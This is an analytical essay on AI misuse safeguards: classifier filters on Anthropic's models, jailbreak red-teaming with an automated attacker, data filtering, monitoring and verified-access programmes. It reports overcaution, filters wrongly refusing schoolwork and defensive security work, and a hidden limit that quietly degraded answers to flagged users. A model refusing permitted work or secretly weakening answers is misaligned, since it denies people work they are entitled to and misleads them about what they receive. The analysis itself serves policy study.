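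The August biology update probably both improved the classifier and narrowed the safety margin. Anthropic says the new classifier is better at noticing subtle differences, but also illustrates the change as a boundary moving through the safety margin. Anthropic continued to block dual-use research, so it doesn't seem to have changed its view of what is dangerous. The announcement gives no missed-detection rate for either version, so it is impossible to say how much of the 85% reduction came without any loss of safety.

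Anthropic said the filters for Fable 5.1 had become better at recognising defensive work, such as fixing known flaws. It kept a wide safety margin because the model was also better at hacking. However, it now lets anyone use Fable to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which programmers write software. It still blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, the form that computers run, because attackers often have access only to these.

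The 60% reduction in cyber interventions therefore comes partly from a more accurate filter and partly from a looser rule. Some of the blocks that disappeared were correct under the old rule, because they stopped a kind of search that Anthropic used to forbid. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* is therefore only partly right to call the drop a reduction in false positives.

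The looser rule may still have been a good decision. Defenders usually have the source code of their own software, which attackers usually lack. This is less true of open-source software, which attackers can read just as easily. However, Fable's filters still block exploit writing, and forbidding the search for a flaw adds little safety if other public models can find it.

Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's filters are as robust as Fable 5.1's. If that is right, the 55% reduction came from distinguishing dangerous requests from harmless ones more accurately, or from allowing requests that were never very dangerous, with little or no loss of safety.

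### How many attacks get through

A developer can't directly measure how many harmful requests its filter misses in real use, because it doesn't know which requests those are. It has to test the filter on requests it already knows are harmful. The 2025 filter missed a little under 5% of the artificial jailbreak attempts it was tested on. At Fable 5's launch, one outside tester reported that the model complied with none of the tester's harmful cyber requests, even with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques.

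Fable 5.1's classifiers caught essentially all of the harmful examples in Anthropic's own cyber test. This is good evidence that the looser rule did not let many more obvious attacks through. But a filter that catches every easy example could still be getting worse at catching harder ones.

Fixed examples also don't test whether a filter can stop an attacker who keeps trying after being blocked. To test this, Anthropic uses an automated attacker that can call the model up to 400 times. When blocked, the attacker can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach. Anthropic said at Fable 5's launch that it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on complex, realistic tasks. Outside testers also failed to find a universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test.

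So the published numbers are weak evidence of how often a skilled and patient attacker would succeed. Anthropic thinks preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and aims to make them take enough time and resources that it can catch attackers before they succeed.

### Why the percentages do not multiply

The reductions come from different measurements, so combining them may not give an accurate total. If they could be combined, two successive cuts of 60% would leave 16% of the original cyber blocks, and cuts of 85% and then 40% would leave 9% of the original biology blocks.

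According to an Anthropic statement quoted by Kelly, writing for the software company Waxell, the September figure is an average per session in Claude Code, compared with the previous safeguards on Fable 5. The November figure counts blocks in Claude Code and two other products, whose users ask for different things. If "previous safeguards" means the filters that Fable 5 had from July, then part of the September improvement only undid the July change, because those filters flagged more harmless coding requests than the ones it launched with.

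The number of blocks also changes when people change what they ask. A biologist who gave up on Fable in June no longer adds to the count. If she hears in August that the filter has improved and comes back with research questions, the count goes up again, even though the filter is now more useful to her. Running each version of the filter on the same requests would give a fair measure.

Anthropic did something similar for defensive coding. It took cyber-related sessions from two older models and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1 blocked far fewer of these than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 or the smaller Sonnet 5. This is better evidence of improvement than the 60% figure, although it relies on Anthropic's own grader to identify defensive sessions.

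### Wrongful refusals in biology and security

The filters also seem to have blocked schoolwork. A columnist in The Wire mentions complaints that a model refused a school question about mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. The column gives no details, but Anthropic's August update was partly meant to help people learning biology, which suggests that such mistakes did happen. In Anthropic's apps, the student would still have got an answer from the older model, so the refusal was more an annoyance than a real loss. A student using another company's teaching app might have got no answer if that company had not set up the fallback.

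These mistakes aren't limited to Fable, as LatchBio's tests of several models showed.

Average refusal rates don't show how much of the burden falls on scientists. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers added more false positives for chemistry questions than for general traffic. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers they compared it with. Using a probe that needs little computation as the first check could therefore shift some of the burden from the developer to scientists, although the second classifier should correct many of the probe's mistakes.

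A developer can also lose customers when its filters wrongly block requests. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that directs requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. A developer therefore has a commercial reason to make its filters either more precise or weaker, and customers can't easily tell which it has done.

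The Wire's columnist makes the more serious accusation that filters hold back security defenders while attackers face none. In July 2026, AI agents from an OpenAI security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the column, Hugging Face defended itself with an open model, while Fable's filters were sending much defensive work to a weaker model.

But the column doesn't say that Hugging Face tried Fable and got a refusal, or that it had no choice. A company whose business is sharing open models has other reasons to use one, such as keeping attack details on its own computers. Anthropic's rules class log analysis and responding to an attack as benign, so the filters weren't supposed to block that work. They may have blocked it anyway, since Fable 5 had an unusually wide safety margin that July and its new classifier was flagging routine coding more often.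 The episode shows that defenders benefit from a model they can run themselves, but it is weak evidence that filters left Hugging Face without help.

### A limit that users could not see

The hidden policy that Konwinski criticised applied when Fable 5 detected work on building advanced language models. According to the original system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic weakened the answers by methods that included changing the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal calculations. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

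Anthropic stopped hiding the limit within 48 hours. Researchers had quickly found the passage in the 319-page system card, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the hidden limit "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff", then revised the system card to say that this limit no longer differed in nature from the other safeguards.

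Hiding a block has a security advantage: an attacker who gets a poor answer instead of a refusal may not realise they need to try something else. But the harm to honest users goes well beyond 0.03% of traffic, because anyone who gets a bad answer has to wonder whether the model made a mistake or Anthropic weakened it. Users whom the filter flags by mistake won't know to complain or switch to another model.

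The AI researcher Nathan Lambert drew a similar distinction in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. The visible filters seemed quite sensitive to him and could be frustrating, but he thought Anthropic was entitled to use them. He called the hidden limit damaging.

### Monitoring and privacy

Anthropic's 30-day data retention rule helps it catch attackers who spread a project over many requests. Anthropic says it doesn't use the data for training, logs every time a person looks at it, and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases. The data also helps Anthropic find false positives, so honest users get some benefit from the monitoring too.

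Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* points out that the rule mainly affected businesses, because consumer subscriptions already included a retention period. Some businesses had negotiated terms under which Anthropic kept none of their data. The Wire's columnist argues that the new rule gives Indian drug companies and clinical research organisations problems with contracts and data-protection law.

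The rule also made it harder for outsiders to test the model. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept a copy of the foundation's private questions. If those questions leaked or ended up in training data, the tests would no longer measure reasoning.

In September Anthropic announced a way to keep monitoring requests without storing the data itself. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, prompts and answers stay in storage that the customer controls, and Anthropic's automated monitoring runs on them there. If it works well, customers will give up much less privacy, and Anthropic will still be able to notice patterns across many requests. By November a few customers, including Stripe and Salesforce, were trying it in a private test.

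Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 with no data retention, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Anthropic has therefore relaxed its June rule for some businesses before the replacement monitoring is available to them. The ordinary filters still check their requests, but a slow attack from one of their accounts would be harder to notice. This may be a reasonable risk with established companies that Anthropic can identify. By default, everyone else's data is still kept for 30 days.

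## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model

A request filter leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model, so it is no use once someone gets past it or downloads the weights. A developer can instead keep the model from ever learning that knowledge, and then doesn't need to check who is asking or why. But the model then can't give the knowledge to an honest virologist either, and the developer can't restore it for her by switching off a filter.

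Language models learn most of their facts in pretraining, when they are trained to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. Removing a fact afterwards is hard, because the available methods usually just hide it, and a few hundred steps of further training can bring it back. Researchers have therefore concentrated on what goes into the pretraining text.

### Screening the training text

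*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of this approach. The team, mostly from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without hazardous biology. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which is small by current standards.

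The team screened the training documents in two stages. First, they used another language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on potentially hazardous biology, and a program searched every training document for those terms. About 92% of documents passed this search and went directly into the training set. A classifier then scored the rest, and the team dropped those above a threshold. Because a simple word search handled most of the text, the screening took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

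The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped everything the word search had flagged, which was 8–9% of documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that this filter caught 98% of hazardous documents, but that only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous. Removing a harmless document does less damage than blocking a harmless request, because a model can usually learn the same fact from another document.

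O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology and bioterrorism. On the version whose answers were hardest to guess, the screened models did no better than chance. They did about as well as the unscreened model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. However, the team left virology and medical genetics out of the general tests because they overlapped too much with the hazardous questions. The results therefore don't show whether screening made the models less useful to virologists, the users it was most likely to affect.

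The team then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on hazardous biology for 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The screened models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Further training on Wikipedia articles, which have little to do with biological weapons, quickly undid those safeguards but did not increase the screened models' hazardous knowledge.

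The protection is less impressive when measured in money. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that undoing the filtering would take less than $100 of computing for someone who already had suitable text. Getting the text may be harder. The documents and test questions that O'Brien's team borrowed had cost over $200,000 to produce. But only one person has to pay, because they can share the retrained model with everyone else.

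Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's training data. The model's accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed about a third of what the model knew beyond guesswork. Scores on harmless tests didn't fall significantly, but when the researchers made the filter more aggressive, chemistry and biology scores fell most. They also added a second check by a larger model, which had best recognised hazardous documents in a trial. This eliminated the benefit, perhaps because the trial used artificial documents that didn't resemble the real ones.

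Dropping a whole document because of one dangerous paragraph wastes the rest of its text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, screened individual tokens instead. They tried to remove a model's knowledge of medicine, as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, while preserving its knowledge of biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only about as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. Dropping whole documents was less effective, giving a model about as good at medical text as an ordinary one trained with 1/30 of the computing. Token screening slightly reduced the model's knowledge of biology, and it worked better on larger models.

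A model with a gap in its knowledge may still try to answer questions about the missing subject. One of Rathi and Radford's models told a user that dry lips could be a symptom of cancer or heart disease. Developers can reduce this problem by training the model to refuse such questions. The models with medical tokens removed learned to refuse more reliably than an ordinary model did.

### Knowledge in a removable part

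Screening works only if the developer finds nearly all the hazardous text, and a developer who wants both a full model and a safe one has to train twice. A newer approach keeps the hazardous text but confines what the model learns from it to a part of the network that the developer can delete. Shilov and colleagues do this in five steps:

1. Before training, the developer reserves a small part of the network for the hazardous subject.
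2. When the model trains on text labelled hazardous, only the reserved part changes.
3. When it trains on text labelled safe, the developer switches the reserved part off, so that the rest learns to work without it.
4. Text without a clear label can change the whole network.
5. After training, the developer sets the reserved part to zero.

The rest of the network could still learn from hazardous text that nobody labelled, but in experiments it learned little this way. Once the reserved part begins to specialise, similar text mainly changes that part, whether or not it is labelled. Shilov and colleagues tested this by trying to remove Spanish from a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn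 from about 1 million tokens. In another test, on Wikipedia, removing biology this way made training on other subjects about 5–6% less efficient.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models with a removable module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. A developer can switch each module on or off, so one training run gives 16 versions. A virologist could have the virology module without the nuclear physics one, while the public had neither. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, switching a module off removed knowledge about as well as screening did. Nobody has shown that this works in a frontier model, or that the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

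### Viruses missing from biology models

Developers of specialised biology models already leave data out of models they release to everyone. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) describes Evo 2, a model trained on about 9 trillion base pairs, the units of DNA. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. They then released the model's weights, code and training data, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains*. ScienceBlog reported that the model did no better than chance on some tasks involving the excluded viruses.

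Outsiders can't tell how much of this weakness comes from the exclusion, because there is no version of Evo 2 trained on everything to compare it with. Maiwald and colleagues made this kind of comparison by training protein models of several sizes with and without viral proteins. Larger models are normally better at predicting what a mutation does to a protein. Without viral data, increasing model size brought only 36% of the usual improvement for viral proteins, but 99% for other proteins. The exclusion therefore made almost no difference to researchers who don't study viruses.

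But further training on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost ability, for less than $80 of computing even in the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it might become a real obstacle in much larger models.

A vaccine researcher could undo the exclusion for the same $80. Most of the missing data is public, so anyone with the skill to retrain a model can restore it. The exclusion therefore hinders skilled researchers and skilled attackers only slightly. It is a larger obstacle to people who can't retrain a model, at least until somebody posts a restored copy.

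Virologists have also built their own models. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses with a unified nucleotide-protein language model* introduces one called LucaVirus, and reports that biosafety concerns had helped limit the use of Evo and similar models in virology. *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale using biologically induced sparse attention* describes another, whose training data included human pathogens. The paper argues that the risk is low because the model analyses sequences and doesn't write new ones. That may be right, but these projects show that leaving data out of one model doesn't stop other developers from training on it.

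Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose controlling the data as well. They sort biological data into five levels and would leave the lowest, which contains the vast majority of the data, unrestricted. For especially sensitive data, approved researchers would run their programs inside a secure computing system and take out only results that had passed a check. The restrictions would end for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, because scientists would need to share data quickly. More than 100 researchers at an earlier conference had endorsed data controls in general, and the paper offers a framework for designing them.

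Developers could release a model openly with less worry if attackers couldn't get the data they needed to retrain it. But the proposal covers only newly created data, so viral sequences that are already public would stay public. It would also bring back identity checks, this time for the scientists who need the data.

### A model that anyone can download

A gap in a model's knowledge remains when someone downloads the weights, unlike a request filter. A student in a country that American companies don't serve could download a model trained without the dangerous knowledge, and she wouldn't have to prove who she is or let anyone store her questions. Researchers could study and retrain it, which critics of restriction such as Jeremy Howard want everyone to be able to do. The model would be available to everyone, though its knowledge would be limited on a few subjects.

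Someone still has to choose which subjects to remove, and a government could use the same screening to remove a historical event or a political view. *Position* (2026), a critique of common safety methods, describes this danger. As with Fable 5's hidden limit, users would have no easy way to notice, so developers should publish what they leave out. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading companies had mentioned filtering harmful text, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how well the filtering worked. Some developers still don't screen for specific dangers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from November, describes removing personal data and sexual content but leaves filters for individual harms to future models.

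### Supplying the knowledge from outside

A screened model can still use hazardous information if someone provides it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a passage containing each answer. Both the screened models and the unscreened one did well. It helped to add a safeguard that disrupted the model's handling of hazardous text, but no defence the researchers tested withstood further training combined with supplied text.

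O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a model can find the information with a search tool, the user can too, so the model adds little. This is reasonable for a model that only repeats what it reads, but less reassuring for one that can combine dozens of papers and work out why an experiment failed.

A capable enough model might also work out things it had never read. Rathi and Radford warn that very capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through screening, or from what they find with search tools. In experiments so far, screening has instead worked better as models have grown. But the largest of those models had 6.9 billion parameters, and none could do the kind of scientific work that made Anthropic put such broad filters on Fable 5. I wouldn't rely on the trend continuing to models that can.

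The same weakness can be useful in a model that stays on the developer's servers. The developer could connect a screened model to a restricted database for trusted users when they need it, but not for the public.

### Which users would pay less

O'Brien and colleagues think screening suits precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with anything. Technical details of weapons fit this description well. Few honest users need them, and a model can learn law, translation or most of science without them. An open model without weapons knowledge would place almost no burden on people in those fields, because they wouldn't have to apply for access and there is no measured loss of ability.

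Screening would mostly shift the burden on vaccine researchers, not remove it. They would need to retrain the model, use another one or apply for a full version. Removable modules make a full version cheaper to provide, but someone still has to decide who gets it. Doctors and biology students would lose less, though mistakes in screening material close to the forbidden subject would affect them first.

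The method looks least promising for cybersecurity. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as writing and repairing programs, and a model can learn that skill from ordinary code. Roland and colleagues trained their cybersecurity module on research papers and left ordinary code to the main network. Deleting the module removed knowledge of the papers, but they didn't test whether the model got worse at hacking. They accept that it may be impossible to separate a dangerous ability from a useful one when the two overlap heavily.

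*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes keeping hazardous text and putting a marker in front of it during training, so that the model learns the subject and can learn when to refuse. Legitimate users could then lose less than they would if the text were screened out. But the knowledge stays in the weights, so if anyone can download the model, the method gives up the main advantage of screening. A developer who wants to release a good programming model openly would probably have to accept that it can also help attackers find flaws.

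## Special access for verified professionals

A developer that leaves dangerous biological knowledge in its model can filter it for most users and lift the filter for an honest virologist after verifying who she is. The developer can't tell from her question whether she is an honest virologist, so verified access relies on her employer, her passport or her past work.

Some virologists will still lack access, and their number is easy to underestimate. Suppose 2,000 vaccine researchers need a restricted model. Half work for organisations that meet the entry requirements, their employers apply on behalf of 80% of them, and the developer approves 95% of those researchers. Then 760 researchers get the model and 1,240 do not. The developer rejects only 40 of those 1,240, and nobody applies on behalf of the other 1,200.

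### Applying to OpenAI

An organisation that wants to use OpenAI's ordinary models for sensitive biology has to complete OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. For a vaccine institute, the process would go roughly like this:

1. An employee proves who she is, that she works for the institute, and that she has the authority to apply for it.
2. She describes the planned research. It has to fit the institute's mission, so a vaccine institute can plausibly ask about viral proteins and an advertising agency can't.
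3. The institute confirms that staff can report misconduct and that it has basic controls against insiders. OpenAI's examples include regular reviews of who has access, splitting sensitive duties between people, and background checks where appropriate. The institute also names someone to watch for insider threats and oversee use of the programme.
4. OpenAI may ask for more documents, both before it decides and at any time afterwards.
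5. The institute accepts a contract. It may use the programme only for the research OpenAI approved, and it must report any suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours.

The contract also includes an indemnity, under which the institute has to pay if someone uses its login in breach of the terms and a third party then makes a claim against OpenAI. Government bodies that can't legally agree to this are exempt.

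A good argument for the indemnity is that the institute can supervise its own staff much better than OpenAI can. But an institute with $5 million can't pay for an epidemic, and liability beyond what it can pay gives it no further reason to be careful. The clause probably does more to discourage small, honest applicants whose lawyers read it than to make institutes more careful.

OpenAI can check some of these answers by looking up the institute and telephoning it, which would have exposed the forged letterhead that Larry Wayne Harris used to order plague bacteria. It is much harder to tell from outside whether the institute really reviews its access list.

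### From selected customers to open applications

Organisations apply separately for GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's specialised biology model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced it on 16 April for business customers in the United States. Customers had to be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and limit access to approved users in a secure system. Amgen, Moderna, the Allen Institute and Thermo Fisher Scientific were among the first customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research*. Foreign laboratories waited almost five months, until OpenAI opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September.

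Those who had to wait for access to GPT-Rosalind lost something, though perhaps not much. On LABBench2, a set of biology research tasks, GPT-Rosalind beat OpenAI's general model GPT-5.4 on 6 of 11 tasks. The largest gain was in designing the DNA and enzymes for cloning experiments. OpenAI also gave everyone a free add-on that connects its ordinary models to more than 50 biology databases and tools.

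OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, accepts individuals as well as organisations. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is similar, according to *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, Liu's account of applying to both programmes as a user.

Anthropic's cyber programme originally offered one level of access to its Opus and Sonnet models. In October 2026 Anthropic split the programme into three levels and added Mythos. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program started later. On 27 August the company said it had enrolled the first participants, in partnership with the US government. Five days later, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. R&D World described the life-sciences programme at that point as invitation-only.

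By November any life-sciences researcher could apply, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Help Net Security reported that Anthropic had recently expanded both programmes. This gave professional biologists their first real relief from the broad filters of June.

### Waiting times and refusals

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page for applicants, gives the most detailed public account of how such a programme works.

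| Level | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Most users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-ins, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but demand was causing delays |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

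In an October version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic aimed to answer every application within seven business days. Its later targets are shorter for simple cases and longer for difficult ones. An organisation that applies for a higher level but qualifies for a lower one gets the lower one while it waits, so a slow review does less harm.

Approved users can still face obstacles. Anthropic warns that its filters may block permitted work while it refines them. Customers who use Claude through another company's cloud service wait about five more business days for Mythos. The cyber programme leaves the biology filters in place, so a team that protects laboratory software might need to join both programmes.

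Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, preferably with better evidence. It describes no appeal to anyone outside the company, and it can narrow or withdraw access at its discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI's biology form gives no target time for a decision and no way to appeal. OpenAI can suspend a customer without a refund whenever it thinks safety, security or its business requires the suspension.

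Neither company appears to have published how many people apply, how many it admits, or why it rejects the rest, so outsiders can't tell how much verification has eased the burden on professionals. Pravin Kaushal, the columnist in The Wire, wants India's AI Safety Institute to treat filters' false-positive rates as published, auditable figures, and to make disclosure a condition of selling to the government. The same rule would make sense for rejected applications, and publishing the totals would give an attacker almost no help in getting in.

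### Two ways to design the levels

Both companies mostly wait for people to apply. Differential access, a strategy for cybersecurity, would have developers look for the defenders who most need a model and help them use it. It has three settings:

- Promote access. For abilities that carry little risk, the developer makes the tool widely available and may pay for training or give discounts.
- Manage access. For riskier abilities, the developer checks users, controls what each may do and gives priority to defenders whose work protects others.
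- Deny by default. For the most dangerous abilities, only a few carefully chosen defenders get access, under constant monitoring.

The choice depends on how dangerous the ability is, how securely a defender could use it, and how much other people rely on that defender. These factors can conflict. Patients rely heavily on a rural hospital, but it may have nobody who can safely run a model that writes exploits. Under this strategy, instead of just rejecting the hospital, a developer could give the model to a security company that tests hospitals, or run the tests itself and send the hospital the results.

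Anthropic already allows something like this. An approved security firm can apply separately to use the model on a customer's systems, provided the customer receives only finished work. Business customers outside the cyber programme can also use Mythos 5.2 indirectly through Claude Security, Anthropic's product for finding flaws in code. Both arrangements give customers much of the benefit while leaving the developer fewer people to verify.

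Toh and Jain's design starts with the AI system instead of the user. It has a bottom tier for learning, a middle one for research and development, and a top one for frontier systems. A regulator would judge each system on its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its purpose and safety record. Autonomy has five levels, from answering single questions to acquiring resources or creating other agents. The regulator would put the system in the highest tier that any of the four measures indicates, so calling a powerful agent a teaching aid wouldn't lower its tier.

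This rule is hard to game, but errors accumulate across measures. If each measure had an independent 10% chance of wrongly putting a lower-tier system in the top tier, the rule would misplace 34% of those systems.

Assigning a whole system to an access tier is also much less precise than filtering one subject. Fable 5.2 is a frontier system, so the design would seem to reserve it for vetted organisations, and a novelist would lose access because the model is good at virology. A regulator could avoid this by treating the filtered version as a separate system.

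Toh and Jain argue more convincingly that independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, should set the tiers and the conditions for access. A company that runs its own programme has reasons to favour large customers and turn away competitors. It may never do either, but a rejected applicant has no good way to find out whether it did.

### Researchers without the right employer

Most scientists lose very little without access to Mythos. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific computing, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and the public Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened.

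The loss could be larger for someone who designs proteins. Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% at designing proteins that bind to a chosen target, which is the first step towards many drugs. Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off, but the public can't switch them off.

OpenAI's biology programme accepts only organisations, so an independent biologist can't apply. Students can benefit if their university joins, because the permitted uses include science education that an institution supervises. A student whose university hasn't applied can't get access through the programme, even if she has good reasons for wanting it.

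A small laboratory can apply, but a large organisation can meet the requirements more easily. A company with 5,000 employees probably already has someone who handles insider threats. In a laboratory of four people, the person who watches for misuse may also be the programme's main user, and dividing sensitive duties between staff could stop work when one of them is ill.

Anthropic's cyber programme is easier for people who work alone to join. An independent researcher or a volunteer who maintains open-source software can apply for Defense Access with a paid subscription, a government photo ID and perhaps a live selfie. This makes sense because people who don't work for a security employer find many software flaws, while dangerous biology usually requires a laboratory that someone else could inspect.

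However, individuals can't get Red Team Access. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for discovering a flaw. A small firm with neither needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and evidence of recent work. A new firm with one excellent tester would not meet the registration and staffing requirements, but it could still qualify by discovering and reporting a flaw and being publicly credited for it.

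### Applicants from the wrong country

Some entry requirements do not depend on the applicant's own conduct. When deciding who may join its cyber programme, Anthropic considers an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could divert the model to other uses or compel the organisation to share its access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or police.

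An honest company may have no choice but to hand over its passwords if its government demands them, so checking the company's honesty isn't enough. But the company can't fix this problem by buying better login keys or training its staff, because it can't change its country's laws.

The US government's role makes this harder for foreigners to accept. Anthropic reviews every new application for Specialized Access, the level for testing power grids and systems that transfer money between banks, with American officials. A foreign grid operator would have to let the US government help decide whether it may use the model to test its own grid. The operator would also reveal to that government which tests it can't do without help.

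Early access mostly went to rich countries. IDM, an Australian technology site, relayed a *Financial Times* report on the June expansion of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's earlier programme for defenders. India was the only one of the 14 countries named that wasn't rich. Anthropic declined to confirm the list.

Kaushal sees the restrictions as part of a pattern in which the firm that sets the standard benefits most from it. He writes that Anthropic says AI could cure most diseases, yet withholds its best tool from people working on cures until they have applied for it. Without accusing the company of bad faith, he argues that people should judge a rule by whom it burdens, and that Indian start-ups struggle with access and price far more than with the cost of following regulations. He also expects rules written in Washington and Sacramento to become purchasing standards, which would then determine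 what a hospital in Kochi may buy.

The column appeared before Anthropic began taking applications from life scientists generally. Its complaint that only selected partners could use the best model is therefore weaker now, but its complaint about who makes the rules still applies.

In February 2026 more than 80 countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. According to Kaushal, it explicitly rejects the idea that only a handful of states or corporations should hold AI capability. But the declaration is a statement of principle and doesn't oblige an American company to give an Indian laboratory access. It also leaves open how wider access should apply to the few AI abilities that might help someone start an epidemic.

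India also offers more than 38,000 AI processors through a public portal, at about 65 rupees an hour. Researchers can use them to run open-weight models or train their own, and no foreign company can switch those models off. But a laboratory still has to apply to use the strongest closed model.

Developers could reduce the burden without lowering the standard of proof by letting a national academy of sciences or a regional university network vouch for laboratories that an American reviewer has never heard of. Developers would need to check each vouching organisation carefully, but one such check could replace hundreds of applications.

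### Free seats that don't open the restricted model

In August 2026, Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 one-year subscriptions. Standard subscriptions were free, and larger ones cost $15 a month. Applicants had to lead a research group at an accredited university or a nonprofit research institute, and could then add the rest of their laboratory.

The offer therefore helps students whose supervisor applies, and it could make a real difference to a university laboratory in a poor country. It doesn't help unaffiliated scientists or three-person biotech companies, even companies with less money than the average university laboratory.

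Some of these people receive grants. Any researcher may apply to Anthropic's AI for Science programme for up to $50,000 in credits per project. In October the programme expanded through 20 foundations, institutions and research groups around the world, according to Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026). Under Anthropic's rules for the programme, the company chooses the winners at its sole discretion, and its decisions are binding. Another set of grants, for rare diseases, has a track for young biotech companies. For cybersecurity, Anthropic set up a $35 million fund of credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

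These offers reduce the price, but the main barrier for biologists is getting permission to use the models. When Anthropic announced the free subscriptions, it said that biologists and chemists would still be limited to Opus models for now. Clinical Research News' *Anthropic Announces Rare Disease Research Claude Grants* (2026) reported that the company's rare-disease grants pay only for Opus or other generally available models approved for biology. A geneticist could win a grant to study a neglected disease and still have to apply separately for the model best suited to the work.

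Giving money and permission separately is reasonable, since needing money doesn't show that someone can be trusted with the model. But Anthropic could combine the paperwork. If it has already confirmed that an applicant runs a university laboratory, it shouldn't need to ask again when she applies for Mythos. It could then spend its time on safety questions, such as who else in the laboratory would use the model.

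### When a real scientist is the danger

On 10 September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked people who were using its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons (*Anthropic Says It Blocked Misuse of Its AI*, Associated Press, in Deccan Chronicle, 2026). Some people were sceptical of the biological cases (*Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, Reuters, in Business Standard). Anthropic had an interest in how people read these cases, because it had just released a model with strict biology filters, and evidence of attempted misuse helps to justify those filters.

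Research that "could have led" to a weapon may also be ordinary research. A working scientist who is blocked by the company after asking how a virus escapes antibodies may be developing a weapon or designing a vaccine. If she is developing a weapon, the case would show that a scientific career is poor evidence of good intentions. If she is designing a vaccine, it would be an argument for more verification, because knowing more about her might have prevented the mistake. Anyone citing such a case has to show what the scientist intended, or at least what she did outside the conversation.

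Suppose the first reading is right, and a scientist at a genuine institute wants to make a weapon. She would pass an identity check, and her employer would confirm that she works there. If the institute studies viruses, her stated purpose would fit its mission. If she is acting alone, the institute's controls might stop her, because a colleague could notice something strange and report it. But colleagues can miss the signs, as they apparently did with the Army scientist who the FBI concluded had sent the anthrax letters.

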